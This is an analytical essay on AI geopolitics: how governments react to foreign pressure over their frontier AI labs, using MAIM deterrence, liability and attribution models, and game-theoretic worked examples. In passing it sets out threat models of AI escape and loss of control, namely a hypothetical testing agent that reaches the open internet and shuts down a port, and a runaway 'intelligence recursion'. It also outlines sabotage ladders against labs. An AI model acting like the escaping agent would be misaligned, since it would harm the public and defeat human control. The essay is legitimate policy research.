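# How governments respond when held responsible for their AI companies

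## What it means to hold a government answerable for its AI companies

Holding a government answerable for its AI companies means threatening or punishing a state for what private firms on its territory build or do. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop the most capable AI models. Governments treat the models these companies (frontier labs) develop as a matter of national security, but each government can license, inspect or close only the labs within its own borders. A state that fears a lab in another country (the pressuring state) therefore has to work through that country's government (the host government).

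Events in April 2026 show how little a foreign government can do by itself. Anthropic, a San Francisco lab, announced that its model Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a wide release would be too dangerous. According to *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald, the company named 11 partners for defensive work, all of them American, and outside the United States gave access only to Britain. The European Commission met Anthropic at least three times but did not get the model. China had no part in the arrangements, although many Chinese banks and energy companies run the same vulnerable software. The European Union can set conditions on what a lab sells in Europe, but neither it nor China can order a Californian company to share a model it has kept back or to stop work on the next one, though the US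 government might be able to.

### Deterrence and MAIM

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the expected loss from it exceed the expected gain. Suppose a state expects to gain g from an act and to lose c if a rival responds, which it believes will happen with probability p. It holds back if p × c is greater than g. All three quantities are beliefs, which is why *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes deterrence as shaping other parties' perception of risk. A rival can threaten punishment, which raises c, or threaten to wreck the project, which removes the gain. If a private lab is running the project, the threat has to persuade the host government, which then has to change what the lab does, and pressure can fail at either step.

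The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state with sole control of it might invent weapons fast enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and no rival could trust a promise not to use them. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. Under MAIM, a major power that saw a rival begin this process would sabotage the project, and knowing this would make the rival hesitate to begin.

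The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM the disruption comes before the feared project succeeds, so its main effect is to deny the project's backers what they hoped to gain.

Sabotage under MAIM follows an escalation ladder. A state starts by spying on foreign labs to learn how far they have got. The next step is covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Then come open cyberattacks on data centers, followed by physical attacks with missiles or explosives, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reserve as a last resort. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state also uses each step to signal to its rival that discomfort is rising and that worse may follow. If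 the rival responds by fortifying its project and refusing to talk, other states learn something about its intentions.

The threat can deter only if AI projects stay visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are vulnerable now, because frontier development needs data centers too large and too hot to bury easily, most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could restrict the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want governments to keep projects visible and vulnerable by accepting inspection and avoiding drastic hardening. The original paper favors remote sites for data centers so that a strike would not kill civilians. Critics at the research organization RAND and elsewhere doubt that rivals could see enough or that the threat would deter a determined state.

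This theory is mainly about states, which race, sabotage and hold back. But as evidence that anyone intends to attempt a recursion, Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of two companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Patell and Guest (2026) face the same mismatch in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the US government could reassure its rivals, and they give three reasons to focus on the government anyway. First, it may buy strategic capabilities from labs that stay independent. The Pentagon has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, the government and labs may grow closer. Third, rivals may believe they are already close, whether or not they are. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state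 power.

That last reason matters most here because a pressuring state acts on its own view of who is responsible. That view does not determine how the host government will respond. Sabotage destroys a company's equipment, but the government loses only as much as it valued the company's work. A government that prizes the company will treat the damage as its own loss, while one that considers the company a nuisance might not care, or might even be relieved.

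### Two rules for assigning blame

A pressuring state can judge a host government by one of two rules. Under strict responsibility, it punishes the government for whatever its companies do, however hard the government tried to prevent it. Under fault-based responsibility, it punishes the government only if the government fails to take reasonable care.

In a hypothetical incident, a lab in country A is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in computer networks. The agent gets onto the open internet and shuts down a container port in country B for two days. Country A had licensed the lab, sent inspectors every quarter and banned such tests on any machine with an outside connection. An engineer in a hurry had broken the ban the night before and told nobody.

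Under the strict rule, country B imposes its penalty, perhaps a tariff or a cyberattack of its own, regardless of the inspections. Under the fault-based rule, country A avoids the penalty because it did what a careful government could be expected to do. But if the inspectors had found the forbidden connection in the spring, and the ministry had filed their report and done nothing, country A would be at fault and would be penalized under both rules.

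The strict rule is easier to apply because country B needs to know only which lab caused the harm and where that lab is. The rule also gives country A a reason to try any precaution that might work, even one beyond what is considered reasonable. After an accident, however, past care doesn't reduce country A's penalty, and hiding the origin of the attack may be the only way to avoid it. The fault-based rule rewards country A for taking care and for keeping records that prove it. But country B has to judge that care from outside, mostly from evidence that country A holds.

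In most places, a foreign state asking whether a government had taken reasonable care over its AI labs would find little documentary evidence to judge by. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, in the jurisdictions it surveyed outside the European Union, the only binding duty to report AI incidents in force on any private party fell on intermediaries, not on the companies that provide the models. In Brazil and Japan, the duties already operating require public bodies to report to other parts of the same state, which leaves nobody outside the government able to hold it to account.

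International human rights law is closer to the fault-based rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of the duty to regulate AI, finds that this law only weakly constrains private developers but requires states to protect life through adequate measures, including continuous supervision, whether a public body or a company designs the system. A state that fears for its survival might not wait for a court to apply this standard.

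MAIM fits neither rule exactly, because it concerns a project under way rather than a harm already done, but its effects are closer to those of strict responsibility. If a lab in its territory comes close to superintelligence, a government faces the same sabotage whether it supervises its labs well or ignores them. Good supervision helps only if it keeps the lab from getting that close, or convinces rivals that it will.

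### Five ways a host government can react

Discussions of how a government would respond to such pressure usually cover four reactions. It can regulate the lab, leaving it in private hands but imposing licenses, tests before release, limits on who may use a model, or an order to stop. It can nationalize the lab, either by taking ownership or by taking so much control that officials decide what the lab builds and releases. It can help conceal a project's existence, location or progress from foreign states, or at least tolerate the concealment. Or it can disown the lab, denying that it directed or knew of the lab's conduct in order to escape punishment for it.

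How well each response serves a government depends partly on whether its accuser requires proof of fault or holds it strictly responsible. Disowning a company's actions is a defense only if fault matters, because under strict responsibility a government is answerable even for what it did not know. Even where fault matters, this defense is risky, because a government that says it did not know what its most powerful lab was doing partly admits to poor supervision. A government that has nationalized its AI companies cannot disown their actions at all. Concealment can help a government under either rule until it is discovered.

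A fifth reaction, which governments have shown in practice, is to defend the company and threaten retaliation against whoever moves against it. The leading case is the 2026 dispute between Washington and Beijing over distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. American security writers have been arguing for a similar stance. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, contend that the security of frontier labs is a national responsibility, not a private business decision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, goes further by proposing a framework for deterring hostile acts against American AI assets. The framework would impose consequences serious enough to make such acts rarer and milder, while keeping responses proportionate. It would also have government and industry coordinate, because private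 companies hold the key assets.

A government that promises to answer any sabotage with force is trying to protect its AI projects from it, which runs directly against MAIM, since Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's projects to stay open to sabotage. The promise need not make war more likely, and could make it less likely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, cites a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. The two schemes rest on different assumptions about what a rival most fears. Protection calms a rival that fears an attack on its own labs, but it makes matters worse if the rival fears what the other side's labs are about to produce.

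Governments can combine several reactions. A government could regulate a lab at home while defending it abroad, or disown an incident in public while tightening the rules in private. It could also nationalize a project to hide it. Some reactions conflict, especially disowning a company while threatening war on its behalf, because the threat shows how much the government cares about the company. The order of reactions also matters. A government might begin with denial, turn to defense when denial fails, and regulate only once the pressure has eased enough that it can do so without seeming to give in.

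### Four tests of stability

Relations between AI powers are stable when no state sees an urgent reason to attack or to race, and when a false alarm is unlikely to start a conflict. Four questions help in judging how a government's reaction affects this stability. Can rivals see what the lab is building? Can the government stop it? Would sabotage stay limited or count as an attack on the state? Does the reaction slow the race or speed it up?

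Governments can overestimate or underestimate what a rival is building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is rushing to build superintelligence, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. Governments can also miss a real advance. In January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that owed much to better algorithms and needed far less hardware than its American counterparts. Such advances are hard to detect because satellite images show data centers but not new ideas, and because the work is spread across many companies, at least a dozen of them in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026)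 adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could enter a war each believing that it would win. Regulation with published findings would give outsiders something to check, while concealment removes even the little information they have.

A government's ability to stop a lab depends as much on how quickly and widely it can act as on its legal powers. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that on Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting both down for everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the order an escalation in Washington's effort to treat such systems as national security assets. Public access to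 Fable 5 returned after 18 days. The episode shows that a host government can take a lab's best products offline worldwide with one letter, but it is a limited example. The order's legal basis is unsettled, because the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, and by June 23 a customer had sued. The order also governed who could use the models, not what the lab trains next internally, which is what concerns a state worried about superintelligence.

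Containment is the hardest of the four to judge in advance, and the nearest real case is from the Gulf. An article from Georgia Tech describes how Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates before dawn on March 1, 2026, the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though it is less clear that Iran meant to hit it. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency justified the Bahrain strike by saying that such centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military does run some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions. Once a company's machines do both commercial and military work, an attacker can call them a military target and the host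 government can call the attack an act of war. But these strikes happened during a conflict and in third countries, so they are weak evidence about whether a peacetime strike on a lab in its home country would start one.

Containment also depends on the options left to the saboteur. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers a case in which labs become so resistant to hacking and covert interference that only missiles remain as a threat. A state might fire on a data center in the mistaken belief that a rival was training its most advanced system there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. On this account, the hardening and concealment that a host government may adopt to protect a lab would remove the milder forms of sabotage and leave only missile strikes.

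The same two authors model the race as a simple game between two states, each of which either races or holds back. The numbers show only the order in which a state ranks the outcomes.

| A state's own payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back (both versions) | 3 | 0 |
| Races, as advocates of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Races, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

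With the advocates' payoffs, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 2 when it could have had 3 if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the rewards of racing because it is dangerous and because the winner may not gain lasting dominance. A state confident that its rival will hold back then gains nothing by racing. This weakens the case for racing but doesn't overturn it, since racing still never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races. The choice now depends more on what each state believes about the other, and a host government's reaction directly affects those beliefs. If Washington takes over a lab to make it safer, Beijing may see the start of a state program to win, and race in response.

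A faster race creates dangers beyond what the labs might build. Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of a sudden shift in power, even if mistaken, could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis. A reaction that speeds up the race therefore also gives governments less time to find out whether an alarm is false.

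## Models of how a threatened government chooses

Foreign pressure reaches a lab through its host government, and the same problem arises at both steps. The pressuring state cannot see how hard the host government is trying, and the government has to control engineers and managers who know far more about the work than its inspectors do. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose effort it cannot fully observe. The host government is both the pressuring state's agent and the lab's principal.

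An employer with this problem can pay for good results, but a state pressuring another government mostly has penalties to work with. It also can't reliably judge the government's effort from results, because results depend partly on luck. The pressured government may find it easier to change what the other state sees than to change what happens. Economists and political scientists have modeled these problems for imperial frontiers, cyberattacks and corporate crime, so their models need some adjustment to fit a government with AI labs on its territory.

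### Punishing without seeing clearly

*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models a government that relies on a local authority to prevent disturbances in a territory, such as riots or raids. In each period the authority chooses high or low effort. High effort is a burden to the authority, and the government sees only the size of the disturbance. The government can instead intervene and prevent disturbances itself, with as much force as it chooses. Force beyond what this requires hurts both sides and does not directly reduce disturbances. Both sides prefer high effort by the authority to intervention, but the government prefers intervention to low effort. Neither side can commit to its future actions.

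If the government and the local authority dealt with each other only once, the authority would slack off and the government would take over. Because they deal with each other repeatedly, they can do better by alternating between cooperation and punishment. During cooperation, the local authority works hard and the government forgives disturbances up to a certain size. A larger disturbance can trigger an intervention harsher than the immediate job requires. The intervention must eventually end, because using force burdens the government, which will continue only if it expects cooperation to resume. For the same reason, harsher interventions have to be shorter. A government that could bind itself in advance would threaten to stay forever, and that threat would be frightening enough to let it forgive more.

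In this result, the government punishes an agent that was doing its job. In equilibrium the local authority works hard throughout the cooperative phase, so a large disturbance is always bad luck. The government intervenes anyway, because the authority would stop working hard if large disturbances went unpunished. Strict responsibility for AI labs would work in much the same way. A pressuring state that punished a careful host would not necessarily be making a mistake, but it would bear a loss that it could avoid if it were able to observe the host's effort.

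Padró i Miquel and Yared find that when effort becomes harder for the local authority, perhaps because it would have to antagonize powerful factions, the government's interventions become more frequent, harsher and shorter. A host government whose labs have strong political friends resembles that local authority. When disturbances do more harm to the government, its interventions become harsher but rarer. This case resembles a pressuring state that grows more frightened.

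Their historical examples include Rome's frontier on the Rhine, where several tribes understood that Rome would hold them responsible for raids launched from their lands. Rome sent punitive expeditions after raids in AD 21, 42 and 50. In the late 1990s, Russia pressed the Chechen leader Aslan Maskhadov to confront Islamist militias that he only partly controlled. After the militias invaded neighboring Dagestan in 1999, Vladimir Putin told Maskhadov to arrest those responsible or face further attacks, and a second war followed.

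In these cases the punisher was much stronger than the punished and could do the policing itself, at some loss to itself. Neither condition holds between AI powers. The United States can retaliate against China, and China cannot run a laboratory in California. The model also assumes that the interaction repeats indefinitely, so it fits recurring offenses, such as hacking by AI agents, better than a project that a rival expects to settle the contest for good.

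*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky 2020) models a defender that, unlike Padró i Miquel and Yared's government, may not know whom to punish. The defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. It then receives an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It may see an attack that did not happen, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. Retaliating raises the defender's payoff, but hitting an innocent party also lowers it by 1. If retaliating is worth 0.3, the defender does so only when it is at least 70% sure that its target attacked.

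How sure the threatened government is of one country's guilt depends partly on the other suspects. Suppose the evidence fits countries A and B equally well and there are no false alarms. If both attack equally often, each is guilty with probability 50%. If B starts attacking three times as often as A, the chance that A was behind any given attack falls to 25%. A can now attack more safely, so it attacks more. In general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack more, because the others can "hide behind" the most suspect. The escalation is limited because suspicion depends on relative rates. If every attacker doubled its rate, each would look at least as suspicious as before. The model has only one equilibrium.

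Baliga and colleagues see this pattern in the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in the attack. In an older case involving private actors, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into Pentagon networks in 1998. The Pentagon attributed the intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic appeared to originate.

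Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence, but it can weaken it. Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can do this, because each possible attacker is less suspect when several could have produced the same signal. Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. A defender that would have retaliated at 75% confidence may investigate further and become certain in some cases but too doubtful to act in others, and so may retaliate less overall. A defender deters better if it can announce its policy in advance, but it should not promise more retaliation after every signal, and may do best to promise less where attribution is especially ambiguous.

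Applied to host governments, the model implies that reckless labs in one country lower the risk of punishment for all the others. If one country's labs become visibly safer, suspicion shifts to the other countries, which are then more likely to be punished for an unexplained incident. A similar effect could occur within a country. When an incident comes from a lab, the pressuring state must decide whether the lab acted alone. The more often labs act alone, the less suspicion falls on their government, so a government with unruly labs will find them easier to disown. Baliga and colleagues did not model this case, but suspicion divides between a lab and its government as it does between two countries.

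### What a government does with what it learns

A host government will often learn of a violation before any foreign state does, and the penalty rule affects whether it wants to know. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) analyzes this problem for companies. Strict liability, the corporate counterpart of strict responsibility, makes a firm pay for crimes that its employees commit at work. The standard argument is that the threat of a fine will make the firm monitor its staff, which it can do better than the authorities can.

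When a firm monitors its employees, it deters some crimes but also produces evidence of the others, which the authorities may obtain. The firm's expected penalty is the chance of a crime, times the chance that the authorities detect it, times the fine. If monitoring cuts crimes by a third and raises the chance of detection by half, the expected penalty doesn't change (2/3 × 3/2 = 1), and the firm has also paid for the monitoring. If the chance of detection rises by more than half, the expected penalty rises too, and a larger fine strengthens the firm's reason not to monitor. The result depends on how much of what the firm discovers reaches the authorities. The effect may be weak for a government that keeps its inspectors' files secret, but it would be strong for one that publishes incident reports, which is the kind of government that rivals would presumably like to encourage.

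A fault-based rule removes this disincentive, because a firm that monitors properly owes nothing for what it uncovers. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) examined composite rules, which combine strict liability with duties to monitor and report. Under these rules a firm can still face a substantial residual penalty, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the harm is 60 and the authorities detect it 60% of the time, the penalty would be 100. If the firm could cut detection to 20%, the penalty would have to rise to 300 to keep the expected penalty at 60.

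Once a violation has happened, the government has to decide whether to admit it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model an offender who is caught with probability p and then receives a penalty s, but who can confess and receive a smaller penalty r for certain. A risk-neutral offender will confess if r is no more than p × s. If the penalty is 100 and the chance of being caught is 20%, the penalty for confessing can be no higher than 20.

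Setting the penalty for confessing, r, equal to the expected penalty for not confessing, p × s, leaves the incentive to offend unchanged, but it spares the authorities from investigating people who confess. The saving is greatest when they know a harmful act has occurred but not who committed it, because one confession ends the inquiry into every suspect. In an AI incident with several suspect countries, an early admission would also protect the innocent ones from retaliation. The discount needs to be largest at the start, when there is little evidence and the culprit has the best chance of escaping.

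Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often too small to induce confession, and that some offenders underestimate the risk of detection or do not know that they have broken a rule. A government could easily be unaware of a violation if its lab had hidden what it did. The threat of punishment can also deter a state from reporting that it has lost nuclear material. A government that admits an incident to a rival has only the rival's word that no further penalty will follow the reduced one, whereas Kaplow and Shavell's offenders can usually rely on a discount once a court has granted it.

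### A catastrophe that both sides share

In all these models, a violation harms someone other than the violator, so the violator needs the threat of a penalty to hold back. With advanced AI, the worst outcome might fall on everyone, including the violator. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026) explains why punishment may still be needed. In its model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy incurs a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and brings a prize V, nearly all of which goes to the winner. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D.

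A state deciding whether to go first compares the payoff from leading, πV − (1 − π)D − I, with the payoff from following, which is −(1 − π)D if the follower gets no share of the prize. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is in both payoffs and cancels out, so the state deploys once V reaches I/π, however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because in it a rational state deploys even though its expected payoff is negative.

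Invented figures show the size of the gap. With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, a state deploys once the prize reaches 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile for that state only above 37.5. It is worthwhile for the two states together only above 62.5, because both would suffer the catastrophe. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the first threshold at 12.5 but raises the other two, so a more dangerous technology widens the gap without making either state less willing to deploy.

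A private liability, meaning a penalty that only the state deploying first pays, does not cancel out. Tan shows that a liability of 2D raises the deployment threshold to the level that is best for the two states jointly. In the example, a liability of 200 raises it from 12.5 to 62.5, and smaller liabilities raise it part of the way. Tan proposes collecting the money beforehand, through escrow accounts or catastrophe bonds, because nobody would be left to collect it after a true catastrophe. The deploying state would forfeit its deposit if it went ahead without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

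Punishment by a foreign state works like such a liability for a host government, because it falls on only one side. This gives a pressuring state a reason to threaten even a rival that already fears the same disaster. But no institution holds deposits from Washington and Beijing, and Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. A state might also be willing to forfeit its deposit in exchange for lasting dominance. Tan would therefore add an agreement to share the prize, which reduces the reward for going first.

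The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that deployment happens at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster whichever state leads, so waiting never makes anyone safer. If one side's restraint led the other to hold back too, or gave safety research more time, the risk would differ between the two choices and the size of D would matter again. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race has begun and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. A government's choice therefore depends heavily on whether it believes the race can still be stopped.

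### How a government differs from the agents in these models

The largest difference is that a government can retaliate against whoever punishes it, whereas a fined company cannot threaten the court. If a state threatened with sabotage credibly promises to retaliate, the sabotage becomes less likely. The pressuring state's fear of escalation also limits penalties, as an offender's wealth does in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

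Governments also control more of the evidence. They can classify documents, turn away inspectors and write the rules they later cite to show they were careful. A company may want its employees to behave, if only because their crimes embarrass it, but a government may want its lab to do exactly what a rival has forbidden. A model in which the government merely dislikes effort therefore understates how much it might gain from the lab's success.

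A government is also less unified than the agents in the models. Foreign sabotage does little harm to the ministry that inspects labs, and the security services may value what the lab is building more than the finance ministry fears the sanctions. A leader near the end of a term may give less weight to a penalty that will come later. Corporate law deals with a version of this problem by punishing people as well as firms, a combination used in almost all laws against corporate crime, according to *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a review of theory and evidence. A foreign state can similarly sanction a lab's executives, but it usually cannot arrest them, and most of its threats still have to work through the government.

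### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. A pressuring state has banned a certain kind of AI project. Without controls, a lab in the host country violates the ban with probability 0.5. A violation is worth 40 to the host government. The pressuring state detects a violation with probability 0.6, and its punishment lowers the host government's payoff by P.

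The host can do nothing, or it can choose one of four responses:

- Regulation costs 6 and cuts the chance of a crossing to 0.1.
- Concealment costs 5 and cuts the chance of detection to 0.2.
- Disowning the lab costs 1 and lets half of all detected crossings go unpunished, so the chance of punishment after a crossing falls from 0.6 to 0.3.
- Taking over the lab and stopping the work costs 15 and rules out a crossing.

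The host's expected payoff is the chance of a crossing multiplied by the value of a crossing after the expected punishment, minus the cost of the response.

| Response | P = 100 | P = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 × (40 − 0.6 × 100) = −10 | 0.5 × (40 − 0.6 × 200) = −40 |
| Regulate | 0.1 × (40 − 0.6 × 100) − 6 = −8 | 0.1 × (40 − 0.6 × 200) − 6 = −14 |
| Conceal | 0.5 × (40 − 0.2 × 100) − 5 = +5 | 0.5 × (40 − 0.2 × 200) − 5 = −5 |
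| Disown | 0.5 × (40 − 0.3 × 100) − 1 = +4 | 0.5 × (40 − 0.3 × 200) − 1 = −11 |
| Take over and stop | −15 | −15 |

At P = 100, the threat makes doing nothing unattractive, but the host conceals the lab instead of regulating it. Doubling the penalty makes every response except a takeover worse for the host, and concealment is still its best option. The lab crosses the line as often as it did without the threat, but the pressuring state now detects a crossing 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2) instead of 30%, so it might conclude that its policy is working.

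Under this strict rule, regulation is never the host's best choice at any penalty. When the penalty is below about 7, the host does nothing. From there to 80 it disowns the lab, from 80 to 300 it conceals the lab, and above 300 it takes over the lab and stops the work. A large enough penalty therefore prevents crossings, but only through a takeover, and only if the host really stops the project once it has control. If the host continued the work in secret, the pressuring state would have created the state-run program it feared.

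The pressuring state can change the result by excusing governments that regulate diligently. A host that regulates then faces no penalty for the crossings that still occur, and its payoff is 0.1 × 40 − 6 = −2. This is better than concealment only when the penalty P exceeds 170. At P = 200 concealment yields −5, but at P = 100 it still yields +5.

Better detection can also make regulation the best choice. Suppose hiding the lab no longer lowers the chance of detection, and the pressuring state rejects every denial. At P = 200, concealment then yields 0.5 × (40 − 0.6 × 200) − 5 = −45, and disowning yields −41. Regulation still yields −14, so it is the best choice even without an excuse. It would also be the best choice at P = 100, where it yields −8 and doing nothing yields −10. Making concealment and denial ineffective therefore achieves at half the penalty what a larger threat alone could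 not.

Regulation can become the host's best choice even when detection is imperfect. At a penalty of P = 200, it beats concealment once the chance of finding a hidden project exceeds 0.29, compared with a starting value of 0.2, and it beats disowning the project once more than 55% of denials fail, compared with a starting value of 50%. Both probabilities have to rise, because a host that can no longer hide a project will disown it instead. Regulation's lead over a takeover is narrow, with a payoff of −14 against −15, and disappears when the penalty passes about 217.

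Two of the example's simplifications favor regulation. The first is that inspections leave the chance of detection at 0.6, although Arlen's argument suggests that they would raise it. If they raised it to 0.9, regulating at P = 100 would give the host 0.1 × (40 − 0.9 × 100) − 6 = −11, slightly worse than doing nothing. The second is that the host picks only one response. If it both hid the lab and denied knowledge of any project that came to light, it would get 0.5 × (40 − 0.1 × 200) − 6 = +4 at P = 200, more than the −2 it would get by regulating and being excused. Offering to excuse hosts that regulate may therefore fail to persuade them while hiding and denial both still work.

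The example leaves out the fifth way a government can react, which is to threaten retaliation, but a threat would enter the calculation at the same point as disowning the lab. If the threat made the pressuring state back down in half of the cases that state detected, it would help the host as much as disowning does, apart from any difference in the drawbacks of the two responses. It also would not change how often the lab crosses the line.

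### Would governments fake their diligence?

One objection to the excuse is that governments would get it without restraining their labs. A host government could pass a strict law, appoint an inspectorate and publish its reports, but still leave the lab alone. Governments under foreign pressure do sometimes adopt rules that they then fail to apply, so the model needs to include this possibility.

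Suppose sham regulation lowers the host's payoff by 2 and leaves the chance of a crossing at 0.5. If it always fools the pressuring state, the host gets 0.5 × 40 − 2 = +18, far better than any other option at P = 200. Excusing a host on the basis of paperwork alone is worse for the pressuring state than offering no excuse, because the state gives up the penalty without making a crossing less likely.

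If the pressuring state sometimes exposes the sham, the host's payoff from faking is 18 minus 60 times the chance of exposure. Real regulation brings −2, so faking is the worse choice once the pressuring state exposes more than one sham in three. At P = 400, that threshold falls to one in six. A large penalty encouraged hiding under the strict rule, but here it discourages faking because it falls on governments that claim the excuse dishonestly.

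The pressuring state must also recognize honest regulation. Each time it wrongly rejects a careful government's record, that government faces the full penalty for any crossing it detects. At P = 200, if the pressuring state rejects a quarter of honest cases, the payoff from honest regulation falls to −5, the same as concealment. At that rejection rate, it would have to expose about 38% of shams to keep faking unattractive. These standards are not very demanding for an inspector with access to the lab, but they may be out of reach for a hostile state that relies on satellite pictures and published reports and has its own reasons to call a rival negligent.

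The objection therefore defeats an excuse based on laws and paperwork, but not one based on evidence that is hard to fake. An inspectorate that has closed a project or fined a powerful lab is more convincing than one that has only issued guidelines. With the independent certificate Tan proposes, neither government would make the judgment, but both would first have to agree on who issues it. Such checks need access to the labs, which can also reveal how close each side is to deployment. Tan expects reliable verification to calm a race while neither side is close, but to set off a sprint when one side learns that the other has nearly finished.

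Kaplow and Shavell's discount avoids the need to judge diligence because it depends only on whether the government reported the crossing. Suppose the penalty is 240 for a crossing that the pressuring state discovers and 60 for one that the host reports. A host that regulates and reports gets 0.1 × (40 − 60) − 6 = −8. One that reports without regulating gets 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −10, and one that conceals gets 0.5 × (40 − 0.2 × 240) − 5 = −9. Regulating and reporting is the best option by a small margin. Because the discount requires an admission, a host has little to gain from a fake inspectorate.

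The reporting penalty has to be within a fairly narrow range, between 55 and 70. Below 55, the host would rather confess than regulate, and above 70 it goes back to hiding. The scheme also fails if denials still work half the time, because a host that both hid and denied would get 0.5 × (40 − 0.1 × 240) − 6 = +2. The host also has to believe that once it confesses and pays 60, it will not face the rest of the 240.

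## What AI strategists and simulation games say about nationalized and secret labs

In the models above, a government that takes over a lab stops its work, and a government that hides a lab makes detection less likely. Most writers on AI strategy instead expect a government that took over the labs to push them harder, and they disagree about how much of a frontier project anyone could hide. They rely mostly on argument, plus one long series of simulation games.

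### A government project as a target

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this the monopoly strategy and argue against it. They picture Washington using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to send AI chips to a compound in the desert. Top researchers would work there, and many of them would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily find the compound, and a rival could strike it before it succeeded. They argue that China would not wait for the result of a project whose declared aim was lasting dominance.

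Hendrycks and colleagues' diagram of possible outcomes starts with China's choice to sabotage the project or leave it alone. If China leaves it alone, either country may get ahead, and the leader may or may not keep control of an intelligence recursion. If it loses control, everyone may die. If it keeps control and builds a decisive weapon, it can crush the other side. If it keeps control but gets no such weapon, the outcome is still bad, because Beijing would treat the attempt as a grave escalation even though the balance of power had barely moved. The researchers call extreme escalation the typical outcome, but this is a judgment, since they attach no probabilities to the branches.

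They argue that putting the project underground would not protect it. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Adding many more chips later would be extremely difficult. A rival could still sabotage the site during construction, recruit insiders, or threaten something else the host government values.

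"Superintelligence Strategy" objects that a Manhattan Project for AI would be visible and vulnerable, which is a little odd because MAIM, the deterrence regime it proposes, needs projects to be both. A single compound in the desert should be easier to deter than a dozen private labs in several cities. The paper considers the project dangerous because of its purpose, but private development differs less in purpose than it seems to. The paper describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way, with superintelligence as their eventual goal. A government takeover would therefore change what rivals believe about intentions more than it would change the research. Rivals might believe that a company pursuing superintelligence mainly wants customers, but they could not believe that of a government that seizes the company and announces a race for dominance.

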